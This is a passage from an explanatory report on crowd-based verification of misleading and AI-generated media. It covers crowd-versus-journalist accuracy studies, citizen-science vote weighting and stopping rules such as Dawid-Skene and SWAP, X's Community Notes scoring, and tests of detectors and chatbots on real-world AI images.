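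In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021), the team identified three main differences between the two studies. The team's own articles all came from low-quality sources, while the other set, supplied by Facebook, included mainstream news. Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, so their accuracy was well established. The team's raters also received the full article instead of just a headline and opening sentence.

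In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had new raters judge articles from both collections. Some raters only opened the article, and others also had to search for evidence. Four journalists rated the same articles. The researchers tested how well groups of laypeople, and groups of one to three journalists, predicted the ratings of a journalist outside the group.

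| Needed to match | Laypeople who only opened the article | Laypeople who searched for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One journalist | 8 | 3 to 4 |
| Two journalists | More than 54 | 7 |
| Three journalists | More than 54 | 15 |

This is a fairer test because laypeople and journalists had the same target. It suggests that crowds can match professionals on full articles, especially if each person looks for evidence. Some of the benefit of searching may come from selection, since only 28% of people assigned to the search group passed the qualification, compared with 41% of those who didn't have to search.

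But the experiment doesn't show what happens with newly published news. The raters saw Godel and colleagues' articles between three weeks and four months after publication, and the set included mainstream stories that the original analysis had left out. Searching may be less useful soon after publication, when reliable corrections may not exist yet. That could explain why it backfired in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, the study by Aslett and others mentioned earlier.

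These results most plausibly mean that crowds can match professionals when good evidence is easy to find, but fall behind when a story is new or its source is trying to deceive them, as is usually the case with AI-made images of breaking news. The studies measured agreement with journalists and fact-checkers, so a crowd could score well by sharing their mistakes, and only items with known answers would reveal this.

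### Voting blind or after reading others

Showing earlier votes can turn one person's guess into the group's verdict. Suppose the first checker calls a picture AI-made on a hunch. The second is unsure and follows, and the third agrees, assuming the first two votes rest on separate evidence. All three votes then depend on the first checker's hunch. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, warns that early opinions can have disproportionate influence when people decide in sequence, as they do on r/RealOrAI.

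Showing people earlier votes can also help. In *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation*, Stein, Frey and van de Rijt (2023) had 4,000 people in 80 communities rate messages one after another. Each community had members from both political sides. In well-mixed communities, people classified messages more accurately if they could see earlier ratings. But the ratings could backfire on false messages, so the benefit depends on who votes early.

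Discussion lets checkers hear one another's reasons, which a vote count leaves out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which one-minute small-group discussions made combined answers more accurate than independent judgements did. It also cites Becker and others (2019), who found that social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation on political questions.

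Resnick and colleagues showed a third group of raters up to four links that earlier raters had found, but not those raters' verdicts. These raters agreed with each other more than raters who searched for themselves did (0.51 against 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and individually they were about as accurate. But it took about 14 of them to match two journalists, compared with 7 of those who searched, and even 54 couldn't match three. The researchers suspect that the shared links led to correlated errors.

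A network can use both methods, one after the other. Each checker should first search and vote without seeing anyone else's answer, and save the links that affected their vote. The network then shows everyone the links, but not the vote count, and lets people change their answers. If someone has found a 2015 copy of the picture, the whole group can use it. The network should keep both sets of votes and compare them on items whose answers are already known, because the second round is worth the time only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes.

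### Choosing the number of checkers and the tie-break

Adding checkers raises the cost, and each addition helps less than the one before. With independent checkers who are right 70% of the time, going from three to five takes 38 extra judgements for each mistake prevented, and going from seven to nine takes 73. When checkers' errors are correlated, the later additions prevent even fewer mistakes.

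A network can find the right number by collecting about 25 blind judgements on each known-answer item, once. It then draws many random panels of three, five, seven and so on from those judgements, much as Resnick and colleagues did with their ratings, and counts the mistakes. This doesn't require anyone to assume independence, because the real correlations are already in the data. For each type of item, the network should choose the panel size and the number of votes needed for an "AI-made" verdict that give the lowest

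cost per item = nc + qmM + (1 − q)fF.

Here c is the cost of one judgement, q the share of items that are AI-made, m the share of these that the panel misses, and f the share of authentic items it wrongly flags. M and F are the losses from one missed fake and one false alarm. Nobody can measure M and F exactly, but a rough ratio is often enough. If a false alarm would discredit a real photograph of a crime, F might be ten times M. If an "AI-made" verdict only sends the item to a specialist, M is probably larger than F.

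The same ratio determines how sure a network should be that an item is AI-made before it publishes that label. The probability should be above F/(F + M), which is 91% when F is ten times M. Suppose that 10% of items are AI-made, and that each checker catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of authentic ones. Each "AI-made" vote then multiplies the odds that the item is AI-made by 7 (0.7/0.1), and each "authentic" vote divides them by 3 (0.9/0.3). The last column roughly allows for correlation by scaling the evidence down to the effective number of judgements.

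| "AI-made" votes out of five | Probability if votes are independent | Probability if errors have a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 81% | 37% |
| 4 | 99% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90% |

Agreement among four of five judges would pass the 91% threshold if their votes were independent. When their errors are correlated, even a unanimous panel falls just short, and a 3–2 majority is more likely to be wrong than right.

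Every panel needs a rule for ties in advance, even one with an odd number of people, because someone may answer "cannot tell". If ten independent workers with the average error rates from AV-Deepfake1M all judged the same 1,000 videos, of which 100 were manipulated, counting ties as "manipulated" instead of "authentic" would catch about 24 more fakes and wrongly flag about 37 more authentic videos. This is worthwhile if a missed fake does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 videos were manipulated, a missed fake would have to do about 17 times as much harm.

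When neither error is clearly cheaper, the network should publish "cannot tell" for a tie and look for better evidence.

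## Weighting volunteers and deciding when to stop: methods from citizen science

A simple majority vote gives careless and careful checkers equal influence, so citizen-science projects estimate each volunteer's error rates to weight their votes. A panel of fixed size also uses as many judgements on an obvious item as on a difficult one, so these projects collect votes on an item only until the answer is clear enough.

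### How citizen-science projects check their data

*Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) reviews the methods that ecological projects use. Many projects begin by testing the task. Volunteers for Virginia Save-Our-Streams originally recorded only which organisms were present in a stream, which consistently made streams look healthier than they were. The error came from the design of the form, so more careful volunteers could not have corrected it. The project then had volunteers count the organisms.

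Training and experience also help. BeeWatch tells volunteers whether they identified the bees in their photographs correctly, and this feedback made them more accurate and more likely to stay. In Snapshot Serengeti, where volunteers name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras, newcomers were right 78.5% of the time, while most people who had classified hundreds of images were right more than 90% of the time. Part of that difference may be because less accurate volunteers left early.

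Snapshot Serengeti shows each image to between 5 and 25 people. Their most common answer was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 88.6% for single answers and 96.6% for individual experts. In a separate analysis, giving more weight to skilled volunteers raised the accuracy of the combined answers from 96.4% to 98.6%, which removed more than half of the errors.

Experts can concentrate on the records most likely to be wrong. Project FeederWatch, which counts birds at garden feeders, uses a filter that flags unlikely species and unusually high numbers. Over three years, experts had to review only 1.3% of observations. Projects also record when and where people looked, so analysts can correct for uneven effort. A verification network needs a similar correction, because the share of fakes among the items people report differs from the share on the whole platform.

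Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021), in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, identified 259 ecological schemes and determined how 142 of them verify records. Experts verified records in 118 schemes, the community in 24 and software in 14. Some schemes used more than one method, and all those that used software also verified some records another way. Only 13 schemes considered the submitter's expertise, so weighting by skill is uncommon in ecology despite its success in Snapshot Serengeti.

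Baker and colleagues recommend that software or volunteers handle most records and pass doubtful ones to experts. They warn that automatic rules need regular updates. A filter that rejects sightings outside a species' usual range will also reject genuine ones when the species moves. Similarly, a filter built from last year's fakes could accept this year's as genuine.

### Estimating error rates when nobody knows the answers

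Known-answer items measure a checker's error rates directly, but most volunteers answer few of them. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate error rates from items without known answers too. They were working with patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) ranks their model among the most influential in crowdsourcing.

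The model gives each checker an error table. For a yes-or-no question, the table needs only two numbers: the share of AI-made items that the checker calls AI-made, and the share of authentic items that the checker calls AI-made. If the network knew everyone's error table, it could work out the probable labels from the votes. If it knew the labels, it could count each checker's mistakes. It knows neither, so the algorithm alternates between the two:

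1. Guess the probability that each item is AI-made, for example from the share of checkers who said so.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each checker's error table and the overall share of AI-made items. An item with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of an AI-made item and 0.3 of an authentic one.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

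Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

odds that the item is AI-made = π / (1 − π) × the product of aⱼ / bⱼ over all checkers j who judged it.

Here π is the overall share of AI-made items, aⱼ is the probability that checker j would give this answer if the item were AI-made, and bⱼ is the probability of the same answer if it were authentic.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 100 items, and that Cleo calls everything AI-made.

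| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | AI-made | AI-made | 16 |
| AI-made | Authentic | AI-made | 6 |
| Authentic | AI-made | AI-made | 6 |
| Authentic | Authentic | AI-made | 72 |

Cleo labels every item AI-made, so an item needs only one more AI-made vote for a majority, and majority voting labels 28 items AI-made. The algorithm detects her habit immediately because, whatever the true labels are, she calls 100% of AI-made items and 100% of authentic items AI-made. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by 1.

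This doesn't undo her influence. If the algorithm starts from the majority verdicts, every item that Ana or Ben flagged already has the label "AI-made", so neither of them appears ever to raise a false alarm. The algorithm settles on error tables in which they catch 73% of AI-made items and never flag an authentic one, and all 28 items keep their label.

Now suppose the network has tested Ana and Ben on items with known answers, and each caught 90% of the AI-made items and wrongly flagged 5% of the authentic ones. If the algorithm starts from those rates and assumes that 20% of items are AI-made, an item that only one of them flagged has a 32% chance of being AI-made, so the algorithm would count the 12 such items as probably authentic. Both solutions fit the votes about equally well.

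There are too many unknowns to choose between them from the votes. With two useful checkers, the algorithm has to estimate five numbers (two error rates each, plus the share of AI-made items), but the four possible vote patterns provide only three independent numbers. With a third useful checker, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is generally enough if the network also assumes that checkers are right more often than wrong.

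The same shortage affects *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used the method to combine two language models' labels for code comments about AI use. The researchers started the algorithm from 400 human-labelled examples. With only two models, the results depend heavily on how well those examples represent the rest.

### When the Dawid–Skene model fails

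Many volunteers judge only a few items, so their error tables can be badly wrong. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes this overfitting as a drawback of the model and proposes variants to reduce it. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each volunteer's record. The estimated accuracy of someone with one right answer out of one then falls from 100% to 67%, while that of someone with 90 out of 100 falls only from 90% to 89%.

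Shared errors are harder to fix. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the weighting algorithm's assumptions that a checker's behaviour stays constant and that their answer depends on the item's true label, but not on its difficulty or on other checkers' mistakes. When five checkers all call smooth-looking photographs AI-made, the algorithm therefore treats their agreement as a sign of skill and gives them more weight, and gives less to a sixth checker who correctly calls those photographs authentic.

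A coordinated group can exploit this. Suppose one person runs three of the five accounts that judge a set of items, and uses them to label 30 real photographs of a protest as AI-made. Because the three accounts always agree, the algorithm counts the other two checkers as having missed 30 fakes and gives their judgments less weight on other items as well. Ordinary known-answer items may not expose the group, since its accounts can answer those honestly, so the network also needs authentic test items on the subjects such a group is likely to target.

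Even without shared errors, the algorithm can stop at a poor solution. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the solution is hard to guarantee in general. A network should run the algorithm from several starting points and treat an item as unresolved if its label changes between runs.

### Stopping when the votes are clear enough

SWAP (Space Warps Analysis Pipeline), a method from astronomy, updates an item's probability after every vote, so a project can decide whether the item needs another. Space Warps asked volunteers to search about 430,000 telescope images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends and magnifies the light of objects behind them.

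In *Space Warps* (2015), volunteers also saw training images, some with simulated lenses and some with none, and were told immediately whether they were right. The software used these answers to build each person's error table. A newcomer's table started at 50% for both kinds of image, so their votes had no effect until they had judged some training images. Training images made up 40% of what a newcomer saw, and this share gradually fell to 10%.

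A verification network could use the same method. Suppose 10% of its items are AI-made and every checker is right 80% of the time on both AI-made and authentic items. Each "AI-made" vote then multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by 4 (0.8/0.2), and each "authentic" vote divides them by 4.

| Votes so far | Probability of AI-made if all say "AI-made" | Probability of AI-made if all say "authentic" |
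|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.04% |

The network also needs two thresholds for retiring an item, which means collecting no more votes on it. If it retires items as "AI-made" when the estimated probability that they are AI-made reaches 95%, and as "authentic" when that probability falls to 0.5%, an item retires once it has four more "AI-made" votes than "authentic" ones, or three more "authentic" votes than "AI-made" ones. If checkers' errors are independent, the average item needs about five votes, and the network wrongly flags 0.4% of authentic items and misses 1.6% of AI-made ones. A majority vote of nine such checkers would get 2% of both wrong, because its extra votes go to items that were already clear.

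The starting probability strongly affects how many votes an item needs. If only 1% of items are AI-made, four "AI-made" votes raise the probability to 72%, and it takes six to pass 95%. Space Warps expected about 100 lenses in its 430,000 images, so each image started at 0.02%. An image counted as a lens above 95% and as not a lens below one in ten million. Most images needed around ten votes to reach one of these thresholds.

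In the first round of Space Warps, weighting volunteers by skill allowed the system to find about 90% of the simulated lenses. It would have found less than 80% if all votes had counted equally. The researchers estimated that only 15% of the candidates from this round were real lenses, so volunteers examined them again. This time the training images were harder and included lens-free images that had fooled people before. The second round found over 85% of the simulated lenses without accepting any of the lens-free training images. Real lenses were probably harder to find than simulated ones, because the team had left out simulations that would be difficult to see.

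SWAP treats a volunteer who is always wrong as just as useful as one who is always right, because it can reverse their answers. That makes sense for someone who has misunderstood the instructions. A network that checks AI content should give such people no weight, because a hostile volunteer could deliberately fail the tests and then give the opposite of the answers they wanted recorded, which the software would reverse.

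### How much effort SWAP saves

*Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (Beck, Scarlata and colleagues, 2018) tested SWAP on old votes from Galaxy Zoo 2. The test used only the first question, whether a galaxy was smooth or had features such as a disc. The training images were 3,496 galaxies, each classified by at least five astronomers. Every galaxy started with a probability of 50% and was retired once that rose above 99% or fell below 0.4%.

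Using the votes from Galaxy Zoo 2's first 92 days, SWAP retired 226,124 galaxies, nearly five times as many as under the original rule of at least 30 votes each. It needed about 2.3 million votes, or ten per galaxy. Galaxy Zoo 2 would have needed at least 35 votes per galaxy to match its own final labels 95% of the time, so SWAP used about 30% as many.

In a separate simulation, Beck and colleagues gave every volunteer the same average error table. The median galaxy then needed 30 votes, compared with 9 when SWAP used each volunteer's own table. Much of the reduction came from knowing how accurate each volunteer was, even though half of the volunteers had judged only one or two of the astronomers' galaxies. More training images would probably have reduced the number of votes further.

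SWAP's labels matched the original crowd's on 95.7% of the retired galaxies, though this measures agreement rather than accuracy. Most disagreements were over galaxies that had split the original crowd nearly evenly, between 40–60 and 60–40, so either label was doubtful.

A few mistakes came from trusted volunteers. A volunteer with an almost perfect record could move a galaxy's score so far that it was retired after two votes, even if that volunteer was wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of votes as well as a threshold. A verification network should do the same, because a single expert's mistake could otherwise almost decide a public verdict.

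By the end, SWAP had not retired about 8% of the galaxies it had begun to process. Some had too few votes, but others were difficult and had received nearly all the available votes. A network should also set a maximum number of votes per item, and publish "cannot tell" or ask a specialist when an item reaches it.

### Allowing for difficult items

An error table treats every fake as equally hard to spot, so SWAP's basic version loses useful information. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017), which used SWAP to search for supernovae, points this out and also measures volunteers' accuracy separately for objects of different brightness. A verification network could keep separate tables for photographs, video and sound, although each table would then rest on fewer test answers. The nature-recording site iSpot similarly gives members a separate reputation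 for each group of species.

Another approach is to estimate skill and difficulty together. Santos-Fernandez, Vercelloni and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing trust in new data sources*, had paid online workers identify corals in 514 images of the Great Barrier Reef. Leaving out a term for how sharply each point separates strong workers from weak ones, their model is

probability of a right answer = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)),

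where g is the chance of guessing correctly. A right answer on a difficult point is therefore better evidence of ability than one on an easy point.

Individual workers' answers about hard coral had a correlation of 0.25 with the marine scientists' answers. A simple majority vote raised this to 0.49, and limiting the vote to the more able workers raised it above 0.53. Combining answers helped much more than selecting the best workers, but selection still mattered because beginners could outvote experts on difficult points. The researchers could sort workers into ability groups using as few as about 50 images with known answers.

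In Clump Scout, a more ambitious attempt, 20,999 volunteers marked giant star-forming clumps in 85,286 galaxy images, with about 20 people examining each image (Dickinson, Adams and colleagues, 2022, *Galaxy Zoo*). Its model estimated how often each volunteer marked a clump that wasn't there, how often they missed a real one and how precisely they placed their marks. It also estimated each image's difficulty from how widely the marks around a clump were scattered. It used these estimates to calculate how many errors an image's combined label probably still contained, so that the project could retire the image once that number was low enough.

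The labels became fairly stable after about seven volunteers, so the project could in principle have saved more than half of its effort. But the stopping rule didn't work, because more than 90% of images passed it with only three volunteers, too few to find all the clumps. The model's confidence at that stage came largely from its initial assumption about false marks, which carried as much weight as 500 earlier marks, while the median volunteer examined just three images.

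Dickinson and colleagues also compared the results with three astronomers' marks on 1,000 images. The volunteers found at least 90% of the astronomers' clumps, but the astronomers had not marked about half of the clumps the volunteers reported. The model gave 68% of these extra clumps less than a 30% chance of being false. Some may be real, since the astronomers were also judging by eye. But if volunteers use a looser definition than experts, their agreement can lead the model to assign high probabilities to labels that the experts would reject.

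### Whether the methods work for AI-generated content

People who make fakes adapt to the volunteers who classify them, a problem that doesn't arise with galaxies. They can also open accounts, build up a good record on test items and then vote together. Early stopping makes this easier, because four votes may be enough to settle a verdict.

Assigning items at random is a strong defence against coordinated voting. If a hostile group controls 5% of accounts, the chance that an item's first three checkers all come from it is 1 in 8,000. If people choose their own items, as on r/RealOrAI, the group can put all its votes on the items it wants to influence. The network should also limit how much weight any one person can earn, and reopen a retired item if someone produces new evidence.

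Shared errors are a more common danger than hostile accounts. Suppose four checkers all vote "AI-made". If checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, adjusting for the effective number of judgements lowers the probability that the item is AI-made from 97% to about 67%. Further unanimous votes could not raise it above roughly 92%, so the item would never reach a 95% threshold. The network would then need new evidence or a different kind of checker.

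A network may never get the true label of a suspicious picture. Space Warps partly avoided this problem by testing volunteers on simulated gravitational lenses, and a network can likewise test its checkers on fakes it generates. But *Space Warps* reports that the realism of the training images limits such tests, so the network should follow the project's second round and add items that fooled its checkers until a specialist resolved them. It should also keep every vote, so that it can recalculate error tables and old verdicts when a true label arrives months later.

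New volunteers need tests early. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (2020) describes a later lens search in which training images made up one in three of a volunteer's first 15 images, one in five of the next 25 and one in ten after that. Each volunteer therefore answered about ten tests in the first 40 images, compared with two if one image in twenty had been a test.

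Skill at spotting last year's fakes may also be out of date. Santos-Fernandez and colleagues used a model that let workers' ability change over time, and found that the average worker's chance of a right answer rose by about 4% after five days of work and 12% after fifteen. But those workers were identifying corals, which stayed the same. When a new image generator appears, experienced checkers could get worse, so the model would also have to let ability fall.

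One simple way to do this is to give old results less weight. Suppose a checker caught 45 of 50 test fakes a year ago but only 3 of 10 from a new generator this month. Counting all 60 equally gives a catch rate of 80%. If a result loses half its weight every two months, the estimate is 34%, much closer to this month's 30%.

The disadvantage of that rule is that each person's estimate rests on few answers. A volunteer who answers one test item a week never has the equivalent of more than about 13 answers, and perhaps half of those are about authentic items. The network can compensate by pooling people's results. If 100 checkers each judge five fakes from the new generator, their 500 answers show fairly well how a typical checker does on those fakes. The network can start each person's error table at that average and adjust it only as that person's own results accumulate.

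A network can test these methods on its old votes before changing anything, as Beck and colleagues did with Galaxy Zoo 2. It should calculate error tables from one set of known-answer items, then compare the weighted verdicts with simple majorities on a newer set. If weighting doesn't reduce mistakes on the newer set, the network should keep counting votes equally, because a simple majority is easier to explain to volunteers.

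## Requiring agreement across opposing groups: Community Notes

Weighting checkers by skill requires items with known answers, which are scarce for political posts. Checkers' shared errors on these posts also tend to follow their politics, so a majority may only show which side had more checkers. X's Community Notes tries to solve this with bridging, an aggregation rule that favors notes supported by people who usually disagree.

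### From draft to display

A contributor needs a six-month history on X and a verified phone number, according to Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*. Newcomers can only rate notes. They earn the right to write notes through their ratings, and they keep it only if raters find most of their notes helpful.

The writer of a note marks the post as misleading or not, chooses a reason and explains it in a short text, usually with a link. The reasons listed in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* include "Factual Error", "Manipulated Media" and "Missing Important Context". Automated accounts also draft notes, and people rate these notes in the same way, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

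Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and must collect at least five ratings before X considers displaying it. X's software recalculates the scores every hour. If a note passes, X holds it for 30 to 60 minutes and then shows it under the post to everyone. Its status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note was written.

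### How the score works

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core scoring model. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's helpfulness, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The software chooses all these numbers together so that the predicted ratings are close to the actual ones. It uses no labels for who is on the left or right. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, the product fᵤ × fₙ is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

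For a note to be displayed, its helpfulness term, iₙ, must reach 0.40. Its viewpoint must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, and its "helpful" ratings must outnumber its "not helpful" ones by a minimum margin.

Suppose two notes each receive 40 ratings, 30 "helpful" and 10 "not helpful". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the mean and leniency add up to 0.2 for every rater, and every rater's viewpoint is either +0.8 or −0.8.

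| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +0.8 | 15 of 20 say "helpful" | 30 of 30 say "helpful" |
| Raters at −0.8 | 15 of 20 say "helpful" | 0 of 10 say "helpful" |
| Share of "helpful" ratings | 75% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | 0 | 0.61 |
| Note's helpfulness (iₙ) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Result | Displayed | Not displayed |

Both sides rate Note A equally highly, so the model attributes its high ratings to the helpfulness term, not to viewpoint. Viewpoint explains nearly all the variation in Note B's ratings. The model predicts 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.61, or about 0.94, for its supporters and about −0.04 for its opponents, close to their actual ratings of 1 and 0. Another 270 "helpful" ratings from the same side would raise Note B's score only to about 0.27.

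### Why a few good ratings are not enough

The software also has to keep its numbers small. It pays a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each mean, leniency and helpfulness term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Explaining a rating by viewpoint is therefore cheaper than explaining it by helpfulness. The penalty also pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that give the note no support:

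iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97).

Here k is the number of ratings, and r̄ is the average amount by which they exceed what the mean, leniency and viewpoint predict. For Note A, r̄ is 0.75 − 0.2, or 0.55.

| Number of ratings | Score if 75% on each side say "helpful" | Score if everyone says "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

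This prevents five friends from getting a note displayed within minutes. An odd side effect is that a mildly favourable rating can remove a note. With 24 ratings, Note A's score would be just over 0.400. A 25th rating of "somewhat helpful" would count as support, because it is 0.3 above the usual 0.2, but it would lower the score to 0.397 and the note would no longer qualify.

Many notes never get the ratings they need. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met the core model's other main conditions but scored below the 0.40 needed to pass. About a third of them (178,783) would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those old enough to have a complete record, 44% received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

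X partly addressed this in November 2025 by adding a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has initially assessed them. The thresholds of 0.40 and 0.5 therefore no longer apply to every displayed note. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model, only 59% of the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026 met both thresholds, although the reconstruction is approximate, which may account for some of the gap.

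Laprevotte proposes going further and publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five earlier published notes on each of eight measures, including the support and opposition from each side. Applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X published. X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, and 86% of their ratings of the added notes were "helpful", compared with 91% for the notes X published. The rule would probably help more readers than it harmed, but about a third of the notes it added early would no longer have qualified when their status locked.

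### AI-made pictures and videos

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used Community Notes to compare AI-made media with other misleading pictures and videos. They took 1.8 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2026 that called a post misleading, and searched them for words such as "photo" and "footage". Their dataset, CONVEX, contains 66,135 note-post pairs with images and 86,131 with videos.

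The researchers sorted the pairs by searching each note for keywords and by having Gemma 3, a Google model that can read images, classify each post together with its note. On a sample of 600 pairs, these labels matched a manual check 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the category. The misleading posts used authentic media with a false caption in 60% of the image pairs and 76% of the video pairs. AI-made media accounted for 16% of the image pairs and 13% of the video pairs, and edited media accounted for most of the rest.

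AI-made content, especially video, grew over the period and was unusually popular. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among each month's most popular 1% of posts as in the whole collection, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. People mostly liked these posts without replying or reposting, whereas authentic media with false captions drew more replies and reposts. A network that checks posts only after people start arguing under them could therefore overlook AI-made content.

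| | Median hours to first note | Posts where a note reached consensus | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, false caption | 9.1 | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| Video, edited | 9.8 | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| Video, AI-made | 11.3 | 36.2% | 81.4% |
| Image, false caption | 9.4 | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| Image, edited | 8.5 | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| Image, AI-made | 11.7 | 30.5% | 69.4% |

AI-made videos waited longer for a first note but reached consensus more often. For images, the consensus rates were almost the same. "Consensus" in the table means that at least one note left the "Needs More Ratings" status, including notes that raters found unhelpful. If the last column refers to the notes that reached a decision, roughly 29% of the AI-made videos and 21% of the videos with false captions received a helpful note.

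Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that AI-made content reaches consensus more quickly once someone has written a note. But they measured the number of notes needed, which was 1.26 for AI-made videos and about 1.4 for the others, and did not report how long raters took to agree. The collection also leaves out posts that users deleted themselves, which some do because of a note.

### When both sides trust the same chatbot

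Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that contributors agree on AI-made media because the pictures contain flaws that anyone can verify, and because contributors cite the same kinds of tools, for example by linking to Grok's replies on X or to shared ChatGPT conversations.

To find out how far such tools can be trusted, the researchers tested three specialised detectors and three general models on 10,866 images labelled as AI-made in CONVEX and about as many authentic images with false captions.

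| System | AI-made images caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI (detector) | 41% | 25% |
| RINE (detector) | 53% | 31% |
| B-Free (detector) | 53% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 31% |

All the systems got worse on newer images. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of AI-made images that RINE caught fell from 75% to 39%, while Gemma 3's share fell from 82% to 62% and Grok's from 61% to 46%. False alarms stayed about the same, so the decline came mainly from missed fakes.

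These figures depend on labels taken largely from the notes, so a photograph that a note wrongly calls AI-made is counted as fake in the test. Gemma 3 also helped assign the labels, which may explain part of its lead. The general models were small or fast versions from 2025 and were given only the image. A current chatbot that can search the web for the original might do much better.

Still, a chatbot answer of this quality is weak evidence. If 16% of images are AI-made, as in CONVEX, an "AI" answer from the tested version of Grok raises the probability that an image is AI-made to about 32%. That probability doesn't change however many people read the answer and agree with it.

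Bridging does not protect against this kind of error. Suppose a contributor writes a note calling the real but smoothed flood photograph AI-made, with a link to a chatbot's reply. If 15 of 20 raters on each side find the reply convincing, the note gets the same ratings as Note A and qualifies for display. The viewpoint term removes errors that follow political lines, but when both sides make the same mistake, the model counts it as helpfulness. Quick agreement that a picture is AI-made may therefore mean that the evidence is clear, or that everyone used the same unreliable tool.

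CONVEX can't show how often the second case occurs. Only 9% of the notes on AI-made images and 12% of those on AI-made videos name a specific model. Some of these name the generator that made the video, such as Sora, rather than a chatbot that judged it. Openly cited chatbots therefore can't explain most of the agreement, although contributors and raters may consult chatbots without mentioning it.

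A network can test whether raters are relying on the chatbot by hiding the chatbot link from a random half of them. If support is much lower in that half, the raters who saw the link were mostly relying on the chatbot. The network should then require a second piece of evidence from another source, such as an earlier copy of the picture or the account of the person who generated it.

### How few notes appear, and how late

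Most notes never appear under a post. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), an analysis later extended to June 2026, found that 9.4% of notes since January 2024 had the status "helpful" and 87.1% still needed more ratings. The helpful share has broadly declined since May 2024. On Meta's platforms, which use a closed version of the system, the figure was 6%, according to Oversight Board findings that Laprevotte cites.

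A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because some notes are wrong and others duplicate a better one. But the rate is similar when counting posts instead of notes. X published a note on only 10.5% of the posts for which someone had written one, according to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data through July 2025.

Counting false claims without a displayed note measures the gap more directly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined posts on X with false claims about the US midterm elections of November 2026. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reports that notes appeared on 13 posts, which implies a sample of about 190. NewsGuard chose claims it had already found false, so the result applies to prominent election falsehoods and is weak evidence about other subjects.

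Notes also tend to arrive late. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days. The median delay from when someone wrote the note was 6.2 hours, and the mean was 21.7 hours. Much of the delay therefore comes before anyone writes the note, and a faster scoring rule can't shorten that part.

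Earlier studies that Laprevotte cites found that about 80% of a post's engagement came before a note appeared, and that notes then reduced resharing by 45% to 62%. If a note halves the remaining 20%, total engagement falls by only about 10%. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would message users about note updates. This could reach people who saw a post before its note, but Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, points out that the plan appears to repeat an existing procedure.

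### Contested subjects and notes that disappear

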